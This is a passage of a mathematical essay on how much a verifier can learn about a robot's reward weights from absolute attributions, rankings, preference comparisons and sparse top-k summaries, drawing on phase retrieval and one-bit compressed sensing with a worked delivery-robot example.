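Bendory and Edidin (2022) give a three-dimensional example in *Algebraic theory of phase retrieval* with five measurement vectors: (1, 2, 3), (1, −1, 1), (2, 1, 4), (1, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 1). The third is the sum of the first two, so the first three span only a plane, as do the last two. The vectors (1, 1, 9) and (19, 7, −21) both give the absolute values 30, 9, 39, 12 and 10. If these were reward weights, the verifier would be unsure of their sizes as well as their signs, since the first weight could be 1 or 19. A format that replaces single scores with combined ones can therefore lose information that plain absolute attributions keep.

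### Why 2d − 1 measurements are enough

We can split 2d − 2 or fewer measurements into two groups of at most d − 1 each. Neither group has enough vectors to span d dimensions, so the complement property fails. For the delivery robot, no six measurements can work for every possible reward.

When 2d − 1 measurement vectors are split into two groups, one group has at least d vectors. If every set of d vectors in the design is linearly independent, a property called full spark, that group spans the space and the complement property holds. With exactly 2d − 1 measurements, full spark is also necessary, because if some d vectors were dependent, neither they nor the remaining d − 1 would span the space.

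Full spark designs are easy to find. Mixon (2014), in *Phase Transitions in Phase Retrieval*, multiplies the determinants of all the d-by-d blocks to get a polynomial in the entries of the design. The polynomial is zero exactly when some block is dependent, and it isn't zero everywhere, because the vectors (1, t, t², …) for different values of t are full spark. The designs that fail therefore form a set of measure zero, so vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution are full spark with probability 1. Mixon notes that checking whether a particular design is full spark is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large design, but four features and seven measurements give only 35 blocks to check.

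### When the shared feature has weight zero

The seven numbers in the example do not come from a full spark design, because the vector for "parcel and minute" is the sum of the vectors for "parcel" and "minute". The theorem therefore implies that the design fails for some rewards.

This method fails when the robot doesn't care about parcels. Suppose the weights are (0, −1, −4, 2). The single scores are 0, 1, 4 and 2, and the pair effects are 1, 4 and 2. Adding the parcel to another feature changes nothing, so the pair effects repeat the single scores and eight rewards remain possible. Alexeev and colleagues describe the same failure for a star-shaped graph, in which every line runs through one central point. If the central measurement is zero, it can't link the phases of the other points. *Robust Phase Retrieval Algorithm for Time-Frequency Structured Measurements* (2016) explains that one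 can still recover the phases of all the remaining points if the graph stays connected after the points with zero measurements are deleted. *Near-optimal phase retrieval of sparse vectors* (2013) states that when no single measurement is zero, a connected graph is both necessary and sufficient.

Mixon calls a design almost injective if it recovers all vectors outside a negligible set. The star is an example because it can fail only when the parcel weight is exactly zero. This weaker guarantee needs only d + 1 generic measurements. For the original delivery robot, the four single scores and the combined effect of all four features (|6 − 1 − 4 + 2| = 3) are enough to narrow the possibilities to w and −w. That design fails when some of the weights cancel. For example, (6, −2, −4, 2) and (6, 2, −4, −2) have the same single scores and combined effect, 2.

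Calling these cases negligible assumes that weights are spread continuously over all possible values, which may not be true of real rewards. Engineers choose round numbers, which often cancel, and some training methods push weights to exactly zero. A reward that gives no weight to a robot's main task is also one of the cases a verifier would most want to catch.

A better choice of measurements avoids the problem without adding any. Keep the four single scores and replace the pairs with three complete deliveries:

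| Minutes | People startled | Charge left | Effect for (6, −1, −4, 2) | Effect for (0, −1, −4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

All 35 blocks of this design are independent, so it recovers every reward up to the global sign.

A verifier who can ask questions one at a time can more simply read the single scores first, then pick any feature with a non-zero score as the shared one. This takes at most 2d − 1 numbers. Alexeev and colleagues mention that an adaptive procedure of this kind needs far fewer measurements than taking every pair, but the useful pairs depend on the unknown vector, so nobody can choose them in advance. For designs fixed beforehand, they use expander graphs, which have few lines but keep a large connected part when some points disappear. In the complex case, this takes up to 236 measurements per dimension.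 This beats measuring every pair only above about 160 dimensions, so it would be of little use for a reward with a handful of features.

### How much error the signs can survive

So far the measurements have been exact. Suppose instead that the verifier knows the sizes of two weights, but the report of their combined effect may be off by up to ε. The true effect is the sum of the sizes if the signs match and the difference between them if they don't. These two values are twice the smaller size apart, so the ranges of possible reports overlap once ε reaches the smaller size.

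For the parcel and the minute, the possible effects are 7 and 5. An error of 1 can turn either into 6, so the sign of the minute weight cannot be recovered. The sign of the battery weight can be recovered if the error is below 2, and that of the startle weight if it is below 4. If the single scores have errors as large as the error in the pair effect, the errors must be below a third of the smaller weight.

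The smallest weights lose their signs first, and a wrong sign on even a small weight can matter. With +1 per minute instead of −1, the robot still prefers the courtyard among its original three options, but if it can take as long as it likes, it gains reward by never finishing the delivery. The safest feature for the pairs to share is the one with the largest weight. If every pair had included the minute instead of the parcel, an error of 1 could have hidden all the relative signs.

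For general designs, Bandeira and colleagues replace the complement property with a numerical version. For a group S of measurement vectors, let m(S) be the smallest possible length of the vector of measurements w·a, with a ranging over S, when w has length 1. m(S) is zero exactly when S doesn't span the space, and it is small when some w of length 1 makes all the measurements close to zero. A design has the strong complement property with constant σ if, for every split of its measurement vectors into two groups, at least one group has m ≥ σ.

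This constant controls the effect of noise. Define the distance between two rewards as the length of w − w′ or of w + w′, whichever is smaller, so that the global sign doesn't count. Let L be the largest number such that rewards at distance D always have measurements at least L·D apart. If σ is the largest constant the design allows, then Bandeira and colleagues prove that σ ≤ L ≤ √2·σ. An exact formula by Balan and Wang, which Häggblom (2026), in *Gaussian Critical-Threshold Instability in Real Phase Retrieval*, uses as a starting point, is

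L = the minimum over all splits (S, T) of √(m(S)² + m(T)²).

If the errors in a list of measurements have a total length of at most ε, two rewards that fit the same report can be up to 2ε/L apart.

Similar states give a small L. Suppose there are only two features, the parcel and the battery, and the verifier asks about hand-overs with 0%, 10% and 20% of the charge left. The measurement vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) are full spark, so exact measurements would be enough. But L is only about 0.07, compared with 0.62 when the verifier asks about the parcel alone, the battery alone and the two together. A robot with weights (−0.15, 2) gives the scores 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, while one with weights (−0.15, 0) gives 0.15 three times. The first robot values battery charge and the second ignores it, but their scores never differ by more than 0.1. Scores with signs would raise L only to about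 0.14, so most of this weakness would remain.

Another weakness is specific to absolute values. Suppose some test states involve only the parcel and the battery, and the others only minutes and startled people. The verifier may work out the relative signs within each group, but no state links the groups, so (6, −1, −4, 2) and (6, 1, 4, 2) produce the same scores. If a few states involve both groups very slightly, the design may pass the exact test and still have a tiny σ. Bandeira and colleagues find this in a family of designs whose vectors overlap mainly with their neighbours. There, σ shrinks to zero unless the number of measurements grows at least as fast as the square of the dimension. They conclude that signals made of "distant" components are unstable in general. A verifier should therefore look for test states that mix features that rarely occur together.

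With only the minimum of 2d − 1 measurements, random designs guarantee very little stability. *Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, asked how stable such designs are when every entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Häggblom and, independently, Shmalo (2026), in *Extreme least singular values of Gaussian row submatrices*, found that L shrinks roughly like 4⁻ᵈ. For 20 features and 39 measurements, Häggblom's formula for the typical scale of L gives about 3 × 10⁻¹², so even rounding errors could matter. Wen, Häggblom and Yang (2026), in *Universality of smallest singular values of random row submatrices*, extend the result to many other distributions and show that adding a fixed number of measurements slows the exponential decay but doesn't stop it.

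Keeping the ratio of measurements to features fixed above two stops σ from shrinking toward zero as features are added. For 80 random measurements of 20 features, a bound proved by Bandeira and colleagues puts σ at 0.27 or higher with a probability above 99%. Doubling the number of measurements improves the worst case by a factor of roughly a hundred billion.

Dropping the signs still makes a design less evenly sensitive to changes in w. A design's condition number is its greatest sensitivity to such a change divided by its smallest. Signed scores for single features achieve the ideal value of 1, but according to *The Condition Number in Phase Retrieval from Intensity Measurements* (Peng, Han and Huang, 2025), no design based on absolute values can get below about 1.66, however many measurements it has.

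All these figures are for the worst case over every possible reward. Wen and colleagues point out that particular vectors can be much more stable. The delivery robot's vector is one example, since its three pair effects determine the relative signs as long as the single scores are exact and the errors in the pair effects stay below 1.

### The global sign

Once the relative signs are settled, only w and −w remain, which is the worst possible pair of candidate rewards for alignment. They rank all policies in opposite orders, so an agent that optimizes the wrong one chooses the worst policy under the true reward.

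Suppose the delivery robot can also roam the corridor for ten minutes and startle 20 people without delivering anything. This option has a return of −90 under w, the worst of the four, and 90 under −w, the best. Both rewards produce the same absolute value for every feature, pair and route, so a verifier with only absolute values can't reject one without rejecting the other.

The verifier can decide between w and −w by learning the sign of w·a for any one a where w·a isn't zero, since that determines all the other signs. The format could print one signed score, for example, showing that startling people lowers the reward. The verifier could also watch the robot. The courtyard scores 1.8 higher than the corridor under w and 1.8 lower under −w, so a single choice reveals the sign if the robot reliably picks the route with the higher reward.

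A robot that chooses partly at random gives weaker evidence. With the exponential choice rule from the first section and β = 1, it would take the courtyard 86% of the time under w and 14% of the time under −w. One choice of the courtyard favours w by about 6 to 1, and three independent ones favour it by more than 200 to 1. If the two routes had equal returns, the robot's choice would not help distinguish w from −w.

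In LavaLand, the absolute effect of a path that crosses both lava and another terrain could have determined the sign of lava's weight, if the rankings determine the sign of the other terrain's non-zero weight. But the tester would have to ask about a path outside the training data, which REVEALE doesn't allow.

### Experts who may be giving reversed answers

A signed observation determines the global sign only if the verifier knows how to interpret its direction. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this direction is uncertain. Several experts compare pairs of trajectories, and some may answer at random or consistently prefer the worse trajectory. The system learns one shared reward R and a trust value αₖ for each expert k. The probability that expert k prefers one trajectory to another follows BREX's ranking formula, with αₖ in place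 of β.

The system uses the expert's answers as given when αₖ is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Only the product of αₖ and the difference in reward affects the probabilities. If we replace R with −R and every αₖ with −αₖ, this product stays the same, so both solutions fit any set of comparisons equally well.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is nearly the only ambiguity if two graphs are connected. The first graph links two trajectories if an expert with non-zero trust has compared them. The second links two experts with non-zero trust if both have judged the same pair of trajectories and the rewards of that pair differ. If the trust values are also scaled so that their largest absolute value is 1, the comparisons determine the reward and the trust values, except that the signs of both can be flipped together and a constant can be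 added to the reward without affecting any comparison.

This closely resembles phase retrieval. In both cases, links between measurements reveal the relative signs but not the global sign, and a link through a zero carries no information. Unlike an absolute value, which has no direction, an expert's answer has one that may be backwards. A signed explanation would have the same problem if the verifier didn't know whether the tool was printing rewards or costs.

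To choose between the two solutions, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber those who reverse their answers. Their method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in everyone, so the first update works roughly like a vote. They compared this with starting from a large random reward, running 200 simulations for each mixture of reliable and reversing experts. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct sign.

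| Experts | Large random start | Start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

They then tried all 66 mixtures of ten experts, each of them reliable, random or reversed. Starting from zero gave the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and failed when reversed experts were in the majority.

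Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a majority rule, not a guarantee of correctness, and in the last row of the table the method chose the opposite of the true reward in every run. The theorem also suggests a safeguard for when the verifier knows that one particular expert is reliable. That expert's trust value must then be positive, which rules out the reversed solution however many of the other experts give reversed answers.

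## Rankings of features and rankings of outcomes

Absolute attributions give the size of each weight but not its sign. A ranking gives only an order, either of features by their weights or of outcomes, such as the delivery robot's routes, by their returns. Of the two, only a ranking of outcomes can show how much of one feature the robot would trade for another.

### Rankings of features

The delivery robot's weights are 6 for the parcel, −1 per minute, −4 per person startled and 2 for battery charge, so the ranking by absolute size is parcel, startled, battery, minute. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change this order. The consistent set is therefore a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

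Leaving out ties and zero weights, four weights can be ordered by size in 4! = 24 ways and given signs in 2⁴ = 16 ways. These combinations divide the possible weights into 384 regions, which are equally large by symmetry. The ranking by size leaves 16 regions, one for each combination of signs. A ranking by signed weight (parcel, battery, minute, startled) also leaves 16. It puts positive weights ahead of negative ones but doesn't show where the sign changes, so the weights could all be positive or all be negative.

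Someone who sees both rankings can narrow the 384 regions down to two. Suppose wᵢ is larger than wⱼ in absolute value. Then wᵢ is positive if feature i comes before feature j in the signed ranking, and negative if it comes after. This gives the sign of every weight except the smallest, which for the delivery robot is the weight on minutes.

The signs of the weights and the two rankings together do not determine the trade-offs between features. A second robot with weights (6, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2) has the same signs and the same two rankings as the delivery robot. But one parcel offsets 1.5 startled people under the delivery robot's weights and 20 under the second robot's. Both robots take the courtyard, although the second robot only slightly prefers it to the corridor, by 5.64 to 5.56. If the courtyard is locked and the corridor is crowded, the delivery robot will startle at most one person to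 make its delivery and will otherwise stay in the dock. The second robot will startle up to 19 people.

A ranking with signs can still settle some choices between two options, A and B. Go through the features from the largest weight to the smallest, and for each one write down how much better A does than B, counting fewer startled people or fewer minutes as better. Then keep a running total. Every consistent reward rates A at least as high as B exactly when the running total never falls below zero. To see why, let u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ ≥ u₄ ≥ 0 be the sizes of the weights and Y₁, …, Y₄ the running totals. A's advantage in return is

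(u₁ − u₂)Y₁ + (u₂ − u₃)Y₂ + (u₃ − u₄)Y₃ + u₄Y₄.

None of the multipliers can be negative. If one of the totals is negative, some choice of weights makes that total's term outweigh the rest.

The courtyard route differs from the corridor route by 0 parcels, 1 fewer person startled, 0.1 less charge and 2 more minutes. The running totals are 0, 1, 0.9 and −1.1, so the ranking doesn't determine which route is better. With weights (1.3, −1, −1.2, 1.1), for example, the corridor scores higher. If the two routes took equally long, the last total would be 0.9 and the courtyard would score higher under every consistent reward.

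The ranking also depends on the units. If the robot's designers measured time in hours, the weight on time would be −60 and time would move from last place to first, with no change in behaviour. A reader can convert "−60 per hour" back to minutes, but not from the ranking alone.

### Rankings of outcomes

Suppose the robot reports instead that it ranks the courtyard above the corridor and the corridor above the dock. Like each of the robot's observed choices, each comparison confines w to a half-space, the part of weight space on one side of a plane through the origin. The half-space is w·x > 0, where x is the difference between the two outcomes' feature totals. The first comparison again gives 2w₂ − w₃ − 0.1w₄ > 0, and the second gives w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ + 0.8w₄ > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives the comparison between the courtyard and the dock. In general, a ranking of n outcomes is equivalent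 to n − 1 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking.

Ranking features by signed weight is a special case of ranking outcomes, in which each outcome contains one unit of one feature. Ranking such outcomes can't show that a parcel is worth 1.5 startled people, but ranking outcomes that combine features can. If we ignore time and charge, delivering a parcel while startling two people is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to the delivery robot and 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 to the robot with the smaller penalties. The delivery robot therefore ranks this outcome below staying in the dock, and the other robot ranks it above.

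Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible rewards than the best policy alone, because it includes every constraint from the best policy and adds others. In their example, three actions each lead to a different state. An observer who knows only that the first action is best may conclude that the other two states are equally bad, even if one is far worse. That mistake does no harm until the environment changes and the first action starts to lead to one of those states.

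### One-bit compressed sensing

The previous section recovered a reward from the absolute values of numbers w·a, whereas comparisons provide only the signs of numbers w·x. Engineers call recovering a vector from such signs one-bit compressed sensing, because each measurement is a single yes or no.

Plan and Vershynin (2011) point out in *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Linear Programming* that the signs carry no information about the vector's length. If c is positive, w·x and (c·w)·x have the same sign. The signs can determine the direction, though. Suppose w and w′ have length 1 and are separated by a nonzero angle θ, and take x = w − w′. Then w·x = 1 − cos θ, which is positive, while w′·x = cos θ − 1, which is negative. For any two directions, then, some comparison gives opposite results, so the results of all possible comparisons determine w up to positive scaling.

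This depends on enough variety in the comparisons. Plan and Vershynin give an example in which every entry of x is either 1 or −1. The vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) then produce the same signs no matter how many measurements are taken, because ½ can never outweigh 1. The same happens if every test for the delivery robot compares one parcel against one startled person. The verifier would learn that the parcel counts for more, but not by how much.

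Plan and Vershynin show that a modest number of comparisons can be enough when the entries in x are normally distributed and most weights are zero. If at most s of the n weights are non-zero, a standard linear program can recover the direction to a fixed accuracy from roughly s·log²(n/s) comparisons. With high probability, the same comparisons work for all such weight vectors.

To learn the length, the verifier has to compare rewards with known amounts. For example, they could ask whether delivering a parcel is worth more than 5 points, and then whether it is worth more than 7. The delivery robot would answer yes to the first and no to the second, which excludes the doubled weight of 12. In *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, Knudson, Saab and Ward (2016) study measurements of this form, sign(w·x + b), where b is a known offset. They treat the offset as an extra feature. The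 measurement is then the sign of the dot product of (w, 1) and (x, b), and since the last entry of (w, 1) must be 1, the direction of that vector determines w completely.

A verifier who only cares about behaviour doesn't need the offsets. They matter for rules about the weights themselves, such as the minimum startle penalty of 5. The delivery robot fails that rule, but a robot with all its weights doubled passes it.

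### What comparisons of trajectories leave open

If the reward can be any function of the transitions between states, comparisons can fail to identify more than its scale. The extra ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where Φ must be zero in any state where the task ends. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the parcel's destination. The delivery robot then earns a bonus for each metre it gets closer and loses the same amount for each metre it moves away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

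Shaping changes the return of every full trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so comparisons between full trajectories can detect it only if the trajectories start in states with different values of Φ. Fragments of trajectories reveal more, because the bonuses on a fragment of n steps from s₀ to sₙ add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which also depends on where the fragment ends.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data cannot determine about the reward, assuming an unlimited amount of each. The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Boltzmann model (the exponential choice rule from earlier sections) with a known β.

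| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and positive scaling |
| Perfect order of full trajectories | At least the same as for lotteries |
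| Perfect order of fragments | At least positive scaling, and at most any change that preserves zero rewards and the order of rewards |

In every row, the rewards for transitions that can't happen are also unidentified, and data on full trajectories doesn't constrain the rewards for transitions that the agent can't reach from a starting state. The last two rows give bounds because the exact ambiguity of a perfect order depends on the environment.

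A lottery is a gamble over trajectories, such as an even chance of two routes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why lotteries matter. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. Both rewards put winning first, safety second and losing last, so even a perfect ranking of the outcomes can't distinguish them, but asking whether the gamble is better than the safe action can.

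*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for choosing among language models. No algorithm given only which answers people prefer can always pick the best model. For example, two models may each win on some prompts, but the comparisons don't show that one of those prompts is a medical question where a mistake would be serious.

Rankings can also fail to identify a constant reward per step. Knox and colleagues consider undiscounted comparisons between segments of equal length. Adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't affect these comparisons, but it can reverse the agent's behaviour in a task that ends when the agent succeeds. An agent that receives −1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that receives +1 per step avoids it. The delivery robot's minute weight corresponds to this constant. If both routes in every ranked pair took equally long, the ranking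 would not show whether the robot is rewarded or penalised for taking longer.

Knox and colleagues propose comparing segments by regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. If winning is worth 11, taking the gamble has zero regret whether it wins or loses, so a person judging by regret ranks even the losing gamble above the safe choice. If winning is worth 9, they rank the safe choice first. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the set of optimal policies even without noise. In their experiments with people in a simulated delivery task, regret also predicted preferences better than the sum of rewards did. However, the approach assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is hardest in unfamiliar domains.

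### Why mistakes can carry information

In the table, noisy comparisons leave less open than a perfect order. The reason is that the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference. Under the Boltzmann model, if someone chooses the better of two outcomes with probability p, the outcomes differ in return by

Δ = (1/β)·log(p / (1 − p)).

For example, if someone prefers the courtyard to the corridor 86% of the time and β = 1, the difference in return is about 1.8. Someone who always gave the correct answer would reveal only that the difference is positive. Comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, gives the reward for that transition. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward of every possible transition.

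Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of how much the options differ in value, would reveal only their order. The amount of data needed can also be impractical. In the gambling example with β = 1, people would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. With β = 0.1, they would choose winning 75% and 71% of the time, but telling these rates apart reliably would still take more than a thousand answers.

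An explanation tool can provide this information without imitating human mistakes by printing the difference in return next to each comparison, as in "courtyard above corridor by 1.8". The verifier then learns the value of w·x instead of only its sign. If there are n features, n such values determine w exactly, provided their x vectors are linearly independent.

### When the noise is unknown

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from comparisons that are hard because the important difference is difficult to notice. Both produce an even split of answers. A standard model rates the options as about equally good in both cases, which is dangerous if one answer contains a subtle but serious error.

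Xing's model gives each comparison its own attention level β ≥ 0 and a default η, which covers influences such as the order or format of the options. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other is

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward the person would find after careful thought. The data determines ℓ but not how it divides between the three quantities. Pick any rewards and any attention levels, and set η = ℓ − βΔ for each pair. The result fits the data perfectly, so comparisons alone say nothing certain about the reward.

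Ruling out defaults helps only partly. If every η is zero, any reward that orders each pair as the majority did fits the frequencies when β = ℓ/Δ. The frequencies then no longer identify the size of any difference, and the comparisons give no more information than an error-free ordering of the same pairs.

A learning algorithm that assumes equal attention can even get the order wrong. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B and A over C only about 60% of the time, and B over C about 88% of the time, so the majority choice is correct in every pair. But the standard model fits a single set of scores to all three percentages as closely as possible, and B gets the highest score because it beats C by so much.

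Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the true log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise caused cycles. The difference is statistically significant but small, and Xing cautions that unequal attention may not be the cause, because combining votes from different people and prompts can also produce cycles.

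Known reference points can restore some of the lost information, as the offsets did in one-bit compressed sensing. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each answer to a prompt has an average reward and its own unknown amount of noise, and comparisons alone can't determine both. The paper also uses the probability that the answer's noisy reward exceeds each of two known thresholds. These probabilities give two equations, which determine the average and the noise.

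A system that ranks outcomes by its own reward has no attention limits, so these problems don't apply to a faithful ranking. They do arise when people rank explanations, as the testers do in the REVEALE study. A tester who overlooks a wrong weight may give the same answer as one who thinks the weight is unimportant.

### How fast comparisons shrink the consistent set

Mahmud and colleagues say in their third proposition that ranked feedback on k random pairs of signed-gradient explanations leaves, on average, 1/2ᵏ of the possible rewards, so seven pairs would leave less than 1%. Each ranking gives a half-space constraint w·x > 0, where x is the difference between the two explanations after scaling both to length 1. Mahmud and colleagues take the halving rule from Brown, Goo and Niekum, who derived it for rankings of trajectories.

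That derivation counts how many of the possible constraints would eliminate each wrong reward. A typical constraint eliminates half of all rewards, so on average half of the constraints eliminate a given wrong reward. Brown, Goo and Niekum then assume that this average also holds for the rewards that remain, so that every new constraint halves them. But a reward close to the true one agrees with it on almost every comparison, so each constraint removes mainly distant rewards and the next one eliminates a smaller share of what is left.

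If all directions of x are equally likely, we can calculate the correct rate. Let θ be the angle between a candidate reward w and the true weights w*. A random comparison separates them with probability θ/π, so w remains consistent with k independent comparisons with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. The expected share of rewards left is the average of this probability over all w.

With two features, θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and π, and the average is

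∫₀¹ (1 − t)ᵏ dt = 1/(k + 1).

Seven pairs therefore leave 1/8 of the rewards, not 1/128. With four features, θ has density (2/π)·sin²θ, and we can calculate the average in the same way.

| Random pairs | Halving rule | Two features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 17.4% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 0.35% |

To eliminate 99% of the rewards, the halving rule requires seven pairs. The actual number is 14 with four features and 99 with two.

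The halving rule also underestimates the remaining share for other distributions of pairs, provided the draws are independent and no comparison ends in a tie. Let p(w) be the probability that a random pair eliminates w. Each pair eliminates exactly one of w and −w, so p(w) + p(−w) = 1 and the average of p over all rewards is ½. The expected share remaining after k pairs is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at least the kth power of the average of 1 − p, or 1/2ᵏ. So for k ≥ 2 the proposition gives only a lower bound on the remaining share. The bound is close when there are many features and few pairs, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to w*. With 100 features, seven isotropic pairs leave a share of about 1/118, compared with the bound of 1/128.

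For a fixed number of features d, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/kᵈ⁻¹, which is much slower than exponential decay. The remaining rewards lie within an angle of roughly 1/k of the true direction. This agrees with Knudson and colleagues, who report that when one-bit measurements are fixed in advance, no method of recovering the vector can make the worst-case error fall faster than in proportion to 1/k.

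The weight vectors of the two robots from the start of this section, (6, −1, −4, 2) and (6, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2), are about 34° apart, so a random comparison separates them 19% of the time. After seven random comparisons, there is still a 23% chance that the verifier can't tell a robot that treats one parcel as offsetting 1.5 startled people from one that treats it as offsetting 20.

Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may not be random vectors in practice. In REVEALE this could help the tester, because the agent draws alternatives from rewards that still fit the feedback. Suppose there are two features, all directions are equally likely to be the true one, and the agent draws both rewards in each pair at random from the remaining set. The first pair halves the set of possible directions, and each later pair leaves on average 7/12 of what remained. Seven pairs then leave about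 2%, compared with 12.5% for pairs that ignore the earlier answers.

Choosing the comparisons deliberately does better still. With two features, a verifier can always pick a comparison that halves the remaining range of directions, which achieves the 1/2ᵏ of the original proposition. For more features, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that narrows the possible weights to a chosen tolerance with O(n log κ) preference queries. Knudson and colleagues cite a one-bit method whose error falls exponentially because it adjusts its thresholds after earlier answers, though this requires more computation between measurements.

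## Sparse summaries that list only the largest weights

A sparse summary lists only the k features whose weights are largest in absolute value. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* calls such a list a feature subset. Signed weights, absolute attributions and rankings cover every feature, and someone checking a reward with hundreds of features may not have time to read every entry. A sparse summary gives the sign and size of each listed weight, so only the omitted weights are ambiguous.

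### What an omitted weight can be

Let S be the set of listed features and m the smallest absolute weight on the list. The consistent set contains every reward v with

vᵢ = wᵢ for each feature i in S, and |vⱼ| ≤ m for each omitted feature j.

An omitted weight larger in magnitude than m would have been on the list, and the omitted weights can take any values between −m and m without changing the list, apart from ties. With d features, the set of weights consistent with the list is therefore a box with d − k dimensions and sides of length 2m.

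The delivery robot's top-two summary is "parcel +6, startled −4", so the minute and battery weights, which are really −1 and 2, can each be anywhere between −4 and 4. Here are five of the consistent rewards:

| Minute | Battery | Courtyard | Corridor | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Courtyard |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Courtyard |
| +3 | −3 | 18.9 | 8.6 | Courtyard |
| −2 | +2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | Dock |
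| −3 | +3 | −6.9 | −4.6 | Dock |

The courtyard is best in 65% of the box and the dock in the other 35%, so the verifier can't tell whether the robot will deliver the parcel. But the corridor is never best. It beats the courtyard only if the minute weight is below −1.8, and then the time penalty for even the three-minute trip is so large that the robot does better staying in the dock. The verifier can therefore still tell whether the robot will startle someone on this delivery.

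Let L be the difference in return between two options that comes from the listed features, and let X be the sum of the absolute differences in the omitted features. The omitted features can shift the comparison by up to mX in either direction, so the summary determines which option is better if |L| is greater than mX. For the courtyard and the corridor, L is 4 and mX is 4 × 2.1 = 8.4, so the summary doesn't determine which is better.

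Subhash and colleagues describe a common way to make predictions from a sparse attribution, which is to run the model with the omitted features reset to baseline values. For a linear reward with a baseline of zero, this is the same as treating the omitted weights as zero, as in the second row of the table. This method predicts the courtyard, which is correct for the delivery robot but wrong for the robot in the fourth row, which has the same summary.

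The choice of units affects which features make the list, as it did for rankings. If time were measured in hours, the startle penalty would drop out of the top two. Multiplying each weight by how much its feature varies between the options removes the dependence on units. For the three original options, this gives 6 for the parcel, 5 for time, 4 for startling people and 1.6 for the battery, so the startle penalty still misses the top two. A feature can easily rank low on this measure because the hazard it describes is rare in the situations used to calculate those values.

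### When small weights add up

Suppose another robot has 102 features. It earns 6 for a parcel, loses 4 for each person it startles, and earns 0.1 for each of 100 rooms it photographs. Its top-two summary is also "parcel +6, startled −4".

Photographing every room is worth 10, so a robot with time for only one job would do that instead of delivering the parcel. It would photograph every room rather than stay in the dock even if the tour startled two people, because the return would still be 2. A verifier who treats the omitted weights as zero would expect that tour to return −8.

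How much this summary leaves out depends on how we measure it. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, defines the error of the best k-term approximation as the smallest distance between a vector and any vector with at most k non-zero entries. The omitted weights contribute 1 out of 53 to the sum of squares, less than 2%, but 10 out of 20 to the sum of absolute values. The sum of absolute values is more relevant here because a single plan can collect all the small rewards.

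Random tests could easily miss the problem. If the robot had photographed each room with probability ½, the photographs would be worth about 5 in every test state, and their value would usually differ by less than 1 between two states. The listed features would explain most of the differences in reward. But an agent that maximises its reward looks for the unusual plan in which all the small terms shift the reward in the same direction.

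Listing one more weight helps a lot in this example. The third entry would be +0.1 for one of the rooms, so every other room's weight would be between −0.1 and 0.1. The tour's value could then range from −9.8 to 10, instead of −400 to 400. The verifier still wouldn't know whether the robot wants to photograph rooms, but would know that the omitted weights might outweigh the parcel.

If all the room weights were zero, the third entry would be 0, so every unlisted weight would have to be zero too. The three-entry summary would then determine the reward exactly. More generally, if a weight vector is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k non-zero weights, listing the k + 1 largest weights shows that all the others are zero and so determines the reward.

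### Finding the non-zero weights

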